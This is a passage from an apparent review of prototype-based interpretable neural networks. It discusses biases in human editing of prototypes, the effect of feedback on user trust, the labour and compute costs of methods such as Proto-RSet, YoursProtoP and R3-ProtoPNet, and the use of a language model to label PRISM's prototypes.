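Poché and colleagues describe a test that can help expose the problem by changing one property of a picture at a time. Suppose a wing has a similarity of 2.40 to its prototype. If the score falls to 0.41 when the hue changes but only to 2.20 when the shape changes, the network is relying mostly on colour. Researchers could run this test before and after people rate the prototypes. If raters preferred the new prototypes for their clear shapes but the scores still depend on hue, the ratings have improved the pictures without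 changing what the match depends on.

The test works only for properties that someone thinks to change. Altering hue or shape, for example, would not have revealed the reliance on compression. A study with people could provide a further check. One group would see the agreeable pictures, another would see the training patches closest to each prototype, and both would predict the same network's output for new inputs. If the agreeable pictures get higher ratings but don't lead to better predictions, they have made the explanation more attractive but no more useful.

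### Rejecting valid features

People who edit a model may delete a feature because it doesn't match what they already believe. This helps when the feature is a confound, but a network can also find a valid pattern that people don't normally use. A doctor might reject a prototype that responds to faint texture in healthy-looking skin, even if that texture indicates disease.

Asking several people protects against individual mistakes but not against shared beliefs. Under Bontempelli and colleagues' rule, a patch is rejected only if at least eight of ten participants reject it. If each person had an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a valid patch, the group would reject it less than once in 10,000 cases. If the patch looked so unfamiliar that each person had an 80% chance of rejecting it, the group would reject it about 68% of the time.

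A better test is to remove the prototype and measure accuracy on data from more than one source. The feature was probably valid if accuracy falls at both the original hospital and a new one, and probably a confound if it falls only at the original. The test can still fail when both hospitals share the confound. Switching a doubtful prototype off temporarily is therefore safer than deleting it, as is treating the user's judgment as uncertain, which iBCM does with "somewhat confident" edits.

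Some of the prototypes counted as false alarms in the Proto-RSet study may have shown part of a confound, so the false alarms don't measure how often people reject valid features. To measure the bias, researchers could plant a feature that is valid but looks strange, then count how many people delete it.

### When users disagree

Users may want different prototypes even when none of them makes a mistake. Michalski and colleagues found that people sorting the same pet prototypes from a prototype network agreed only about half the time. If some users group pets by breed and others by pose, averaging their answers may produce prototypes that make sense to neither group. A majority vote gives a clearer result but could remove a rare form of a class because most users have never seen it.

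Personal versions avoid this conflict but make it harder for people to discuss the model. Suppose two users each edit their own copy of the toy network, with the foreign weights at zero. If one deletes Woodpecker A, the two species tie, while if the other deletes Woodpecker B, the woodpecker's probability is 79%. The two users would then see different explanations and confidence levels for the same picture, perhaps without realising why.

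Personalising only the displayed pictures would keep the network's outputs the same for everyone. But each user might then choose pictures that match their own idea of what the network does, which would bring back the problem of plausible but unfaithful explanations.

A reasonable compromise is to keep one shared network, record each user's changes to it, and alert users when their own version gives a different answer from the shared one. Changes to the shared network could require agreement among people with relevant expertise or, if they disagree, evidence from new data. These effects of personal versions follow from how the networks compute their outputs, but a user study would be needed to measure how much confusion they cause in practice.

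### Researchers who choose the prototypes

Researchers can also introduce bias into their own studies. They are the easiest people to ask for prototypes or feedback, but they know how the model works, may know which test cases participants will see, and usually hope for a particular result. Bontempelli and colleagues used their own feedback in their X-ray experiment, and PW-Net's creators may have chosen its prototypes themselves.

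Researchers can unintentionally bias a comparison. Suppose they keep the best of five hand-picked sets of prototypes but run the selection algorithm only once. If people and the algorithm produce equally good sets on average, and the quality of the sets is normally distributed, the best of the five will still be, on average, about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The advantage would be smaller if the researchers couldn't tell exactly which set participants would rate highest.

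Bias can also favor the automatic method, since researchers promoting it have little reason to search for the best human choices. How much this has affected particular results for prototype networks can only be inferred. A fairly simple remedy is to have people with no stake in the result choose the prototypes before anyone selects the test cases, and to give them and the algorithm the same number of attempts.

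### How giving feedback affects trust

Giving feedback can change how people see a system. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan found that people who corrected a face detector trusted it less and underestimated its accuracy, compared with people who didn't. This happened whether the detector improved, stayed the same or got worse.

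The same researchers expanded this experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. Their 107 participants reviewed three rounds of 30 images, and the detector's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. Some participants only said whether each output was correct, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told some people in each group that the detector was learning from their feedback, although it never changed.

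The abstract says that feedback lowered trust, but the expanded experiment found no significant difference in trust between the groups. Estimated accuracy didn't differ significantly either, though the result was close to the 5% threshold. The only significant effect was that people who corrected the boxes thought the detector had changed more for the worse. Believing that the detector was learning had no significant effect on any measure. The expanded experiment also reused data from the 2020 study for two of its four groups, so it doesn't independently confirm the original result.

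The researchers then ran two experiments on text, with 144 crowd workers and 94 students. A system decided whether passages came from history or computer science textbooks and listed the five words that most influenced its decision. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the system's decisions and rated the words, and a third also chose better words. Feedback had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy.

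Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan suggest that giving feedback lowers people's opinion of a system when the task has one right answer, because it draws their attention to obvious mistakes. Choosing important words is more a matter of opinion and may feel to people like teaching the system to reason as they do. However, the tasks also differed in other ways, including how much the system explained, so the experiments don't establish the cause.

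If the suggestion is right, marking patches of background could lower people's trust in a prototype network, while choosing the most typical wing might not. This is an inference, since none of the experiments used prototypes. Lower trust is appropriate when the network relies on backgrounds, so studies should compare people's estimates of its accuracy with its actual accuracy.

As a remedy, the researchers recommend letting users influence how a system behaves rather than only correct its mistakes. They also cite evidence that people who see no effect from their feedback can become more frustrated than if they could not give any. Proto-RSet could cause this frustration if it does not remove a prototype when asked, and ProtoPDebug could do so if it relearns a confound that the user had rejected.

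### Grading one's own edits

The text experiments also cast doubt on studies in which participants rate a model before and after editing it. Every group, including the people who gave no feedback, thought the system became more accurate over the three rounds, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. The students also rated the listed words as more relevant in the last round than in the first. People may become more accepting of a system's reasoning as they get used to it.

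Giving users control may add to this effect. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* cites a study of a system that recommends research papers. Users who could adjust its settings judged the same recommendations more relevant.

The higher ratings that users of iBCM and YoursProtoP gave their own edits could therefore partly reflect imagined improvement. Neither study's design can separate this bias from a real improvement.

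Researchers could measure the bias with a sham edit. YoursProtoP makes this easy because it begins each split by creating two identical copies of a prototype. Some participants could sort the patches as usual but then see these untrained copies, each with a random half of the original patches. If ratings rose by 1.0 point after real splits and 0.6 after sham ones, the split itself would account for 0.4 points.

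The sham has to be convincing, which is difficult. In the face-detection experiment, participants who were told that the system was learning from them waited 45 seconds between rounds for a fake update. Their average agreement that the system used their feedback correctly was 4.71 on a seven-point scale, just above the midpoint.

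## What does human input cost, and how much of it can be automated?

Most safeguards against bias, such as asking several people or adding sham edits, also add work. So far that work has been cheap. In the studies of YoursProtoP and Proto-RSet, participants spent an average of 6 to 34 minutes and were paid ordinary rates for online work. The cost rises quickly if people have to examine every prototype closely, or if only an expert can judge them. For some kinds of pictures, an algorithm can sort prototypes about as well as a second person, but it's much less clear what the algorithm overlooks.

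### What each method asks of people

The table covers the main experiments with each method. For YoursProtoP it gives the figures for birds.

| Method | What a person does | Judgments collected | Who gave them | Time per person | Computing time after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | marks the relevant parts of an image | 30 marked images | one radiologist | not reported | needs training; time not reported |
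| ProtoPDebug | says which highlighted patches to forget or keep | 3 examples for the coloured squares; ten people per round for natural backgrounds | researchers for the squares, lay people for the backgrounds | not reported (2022 version) | 5–30 minutes per run |
| R3-ProtoPNet | rates a highlighted area from 1 to 5 | 4,200 ratings (700 pictures, six people each) | lay people | not reported | not reported |
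| Proto-RSet | removes prototypes that show a coloured square | about 81 removals per person, from 1,509 prototypes | 31 lay people | 33.6 minutes | 2.1 minutes in total |
| YoursProtoP | finds mixed prototypes, sorts their patches and judges the result | about 120 decisions per person, for ten prototypes | 18 lay people | 6 minutes 9 seconds | during the session; time per split not reported |

A mask drawn by a radiologist probably takes far longer than a rating from 1 to 5, so the number of judgments is a poor measure of the work involved. For IAIA-BL, the radiologist circled the most prominent features of each edge and traced the rest with lines. Barnett and colleagues call such annotations expensive, and they designed the method to need them for only 30 of its 1,136 images (2.6%).

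Bontempelli and colleagues argue that clicking on a bad prototype takes less effort than drawing masks. That's plausible, but without timings for both tasks it is hard to say how much work clicking saves.

### Waiting for the model

An expert who has to wait hours for an updated model will probably leave and come back another day. Donnelly and colleagues describe a cycle in which a domain expert gives feedback, a machine-learning engineer changes the training, and both wait for the new network. A few rounds can take days or weeks.

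Donnelly and colleagues timed several methods on the removals their participants had chosen. ProtoPDebug needed 93.7 minutes of computing on average, retraining only the final layer took 8.4 minutes, and Proto-RSet took 2.1. The comparison favored the slower methods, because Proto-RSet's total included every update during a session, while the others ran only once. Four rounds with ProtoPDebug would take more than six hours. ProtoPDebug's developers report runs of 5 to 30 minutes, but they mostly worked with five species rather than 200.

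Proto-RSet's speed depends on work done beforehand. In their main experiments, Donnelly and colleagues spent 72 hours of processor time searching for a good network for each combination of dataset and backbone. Preparing the set of alternatives then took less than 20 minutes.

Memory could also become a limit, because the matrix H has a row and a column for every weight that can vary. H takes up 16 megabytes with 2,000 such weights and would take up 640 gigabytes with 400,000. (Donnelly and colleagues give figures eight times as large, apparently because they counted bits as bytes.) Restricting each prototype to its own class therefore makes the method practical as well as easier to follow.

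YoursProtoP needs more hardware while people are using it. Michalski and colleagues ran the study on machines with eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips commonly used to train neural networks) and allowed at most two users at once, so that the splits would be ready before users finished sorting. At that ratio, 20 simultaneous users would need 80 GPUs.

If no user were waiting, a single GPU could choose and split ten prototypes in under an hour. A small team could therefore collect everyone's answers first and train the splits overnight. But people would have to return later to check whether the new prototypes matched what they had in mind.

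### The price of checking every prototype

Michalski and colleagues paid participants £12.84 an hour, so sorting ten bird prototypes cost about £1.32 per person. Donnelly and colleagues' bird network had 1,509 prototypes. If every one of them took as long as those ten, the total would be

369 seconds ÷ 10 × 1,509 ≈ 55,700 seconds ≈ 15.5 hours

Paying one person to judge every prototype would cost about £199. If ten people judged every prototype, as in Bontempelli and colleagues' bird experiment, it would take 155 hours in total and cost nearly £2,000.

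This estimate applies lay wages and the time for one task to a different model. It is probably too high for lay people, because the ten prototypes were the ones an algorithm ranked as most suspect. Each prototype took one decision, plus 12 more if participants called it mixed, which they did 91.7% of the time for these ten. The ten therefore took 10 × (1 + 0.917 × 12), or about 120 decisions, as in the table. If only a fifth of the 1,509 prototypes were mixed and each decision still took about 3 seconds, the whole job would take 4.4 hours and cost £56.

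Human input costs much less when the question is easier. Participants in the Proto-RSet study reviewed the same number of prototypes in 33.6 minutes, which comes to $8.40 each at $15 an hour. They were looking for bright squares and could dismiss most prototypes at a glance. Deciding whether ten patches show the same part of a bird takes longer, as would deciding whether a faint texture in an X-ray is a sign of disease.

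Experts cost more. At an assumed £100 an hour, the same 15.5 hours would cost about £1,550. Barnett and colleagues point out that even experienced radiologists often disagree about mammograms, so one expert may not be enough. It would be sensible to have several radiologists mark the same few images before paying one to mark hundreds.

### Showing people only the suspects

The simplest way to save labour is to show people fewer prototypes. In Michalski and colleagues' study, the algorithm that looks for separate groups of patches cut the number of prototypes people had to look at from hundreds to ten. It also proposed groups for each prototype's patches, which the researchers could compare with the groups people made.

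| Pictures | Agreement between users and the algorithm | Agreement between two users | Average time per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 92% | 89% | 6 min 9 s |
| Cars | 78% | 87% | 9 min 45 s |
| Pets | 54% | 50% | 7 min 58 s |

Agreement between two users is the right standard for judging the algorithm, because no algorithm can match everyone when people disagree. For birds, the algorithm agreed with users about as well as they agreed with one another, so it could probably replace a second person, and perhaps the first. For cars, it fell 9 points short, which suggests that people see distinctions that the network's vectors don't capture. For pets, neither people nor the algorithm sorted reliably, and automating it would only hide the disagreement.

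These percentages describe how well the algorithm sorts the patches of prototypes it has already flagged. Nobody looked at the prototypes it didn't flag, which may include some of the worst mixtures.

Researchers could estimate how many mixed prototypes the algorithm misses by showing people a random sample of 50 unflagged prototypes and asking only whether each is mixed. At about 3 seconds per answer, this would take each person less than three minutes. If people called ten of the 50 mixed, roughly a fifth of all unflagged prototypes would be mixed, and showing people only the flagged ones would miss too many to justify the time saved.

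### Training a stand-in for the rater

R3-ProtoPNet's reward model saves labour in a different way, by learning from a sample of human ratings and then rating everything else. Each of the 2,000 bird prototypes belongs to a class with about 30 training pictures, so there are about 60,000 combinations of prototype and picture to rate. Having six people rate each combination would require about 360,000 ratings. Li and colleagues collected 4,200 and used 3,000 for training.

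They also tested how few ratings would do.

| Rated pictures used for training | Reward model correct on test pairs | Accuracy of the six improved networks combined |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.5% | 77.7% |
| 200 | 77.3% | 80.2% |
| 300 | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| 400 | 88.7% | 84.0% |
| 500 | 90.1% | 84.4% |

The first 200 rated pictures lowered classification accuracy below the original networks' combined 82.9%. The last 100, which took 600 individual ratings, added only 0.3 percentage points. A few hundred rated pictures is therefore a reasonable target for a team on a small budget, but a team that can't afford that many would do better to collect none.

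The 90.1% probably overstates how well the reward model can replace a rater. The 200 test pictures make 19,900 pairs, but Li and colleagues tested about 14,000. They apparently left out pairs with similar ratings, as they did in training, and those are the hardest to get right.

Each new subject also needs its own ratings. Li and colleagues had to train a new reward model when they moved from birds to cars. For medical images, experts would have to supply the ratings, though rating a few hundred pictures is still far less work than rating every combination.

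### Having a language model name the prototypes

Language models offer a way to remove the rater altogether. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, published in July, introduced PRISM, a language model that uses prototypes to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). At each position, it compares its internal vector with a bank of prototypes and keeps a few of the closest. The score for each possible next token is then

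score = contribution of the remainder + Σ (activation × contribution of the prototype)

The remainder is the part of the internal vector that the active prototypes don't explain. A prototype that adds 2.0 to the score for "help" at full strength contributes 1.2 when its activation is 0.6.

PRISM has no projection step, so its prototypes are cluster centres near many real passages rather than copies of one. They are harder to show to people than a picture of a wing, so a short label is more useful.

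Ley and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write the labels. For each prototype, Claude received the tokens whose scores the prototype raises most and summaries of the passages that strongly activate the prototype, then wrote a short name and description. The researchers read the results and defined broad categories. In a second pass, Claude assigned each prototype a category, a grammatical role and sometimes a subject area. People still chose the categories, but they didn't have to label each prototype themselves.

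Ley and colleagues intend the labels only as lightweight summaries of surface behaviour, to help people navigate the prototypes. That use is reasonable because the labels play no part in the computation, so a wrong label can't change PRISM's output. It could still mislead a reader who relies on it to decide which prototype to suppress. The labels also don't describe the remainder, so a prediction that depends mostly on the remainder would stay largely unexplained even if every label were right.

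Whether machine judgments match people's depends on the task. Michalski and colleagues (2025) found close agreement for birds and very little for pets. In Pardyl and colleagues' 2026 study of DisParQ, an automatic test and human participants favoured the same method, but this agreement was about ranking whole methods, not judging individual prototypes.

Labels like PRISM's would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could show people a label and four passages, only one of which strongly activates the prototype, and ask them to pick that passage. Another group could do the same with human-written labels. If both groups did equally well, the machine labels would be good enough for this purpose, and much cheaper.

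### Can anyone repeat the choice?

Vamshi and Yang argue for selecting PW-Net's prototypes automatically because human selection is costly, hard to scale and hard to reproduce. Human choices are indeed hard to reproduce if researchers publish only the results, but researchers could largely address this by publishing the chosen examples, the instructions and the pool from which people chose. Repeating the survey with new people would then show how much the choice depends on who makes it.

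Automatic methods don't guarantee consistent results either. Borzillo and colleagues report a Car Racing score of 112.05 for PW-Net*, the variant that learns its prototypes, but Vamshi and Yang report −10.23. Labels from a commercial language model could also change when its developer updates or withdraws it, so researchers would need to save the labels as well as the prompts.

The time people need is a weaker argument against human input when there are only a few prototypes. Vamshi and Yang's selection method takes about seven hours of computing, or two when it runs in parallel. One person could probably choose four pictures of a racing car much faster, although a survey of many people would take longer.

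### States that people can't read

Paying more people to choose prototypes won't produce better ones if people can't judge the examples at all, as with the long lists of joint angles and other quantities in Humanoid Standup. Vamshi and Yang's algorithm can still choose prototypes in such cases because it needs only the agent's internal vectors and actions.

Even so, a person has to decide what the prototypes should represent. Vamshi and Yang label each state by its strongest control, ignoring the direction of the movement. With 17 controls and one prototype for each, a state in which the agent bends a joint could belong to the same class as one in which it straightens that joint. The prototype would show only one of these movements, and a viewer couldn't tell that it also represents the other.
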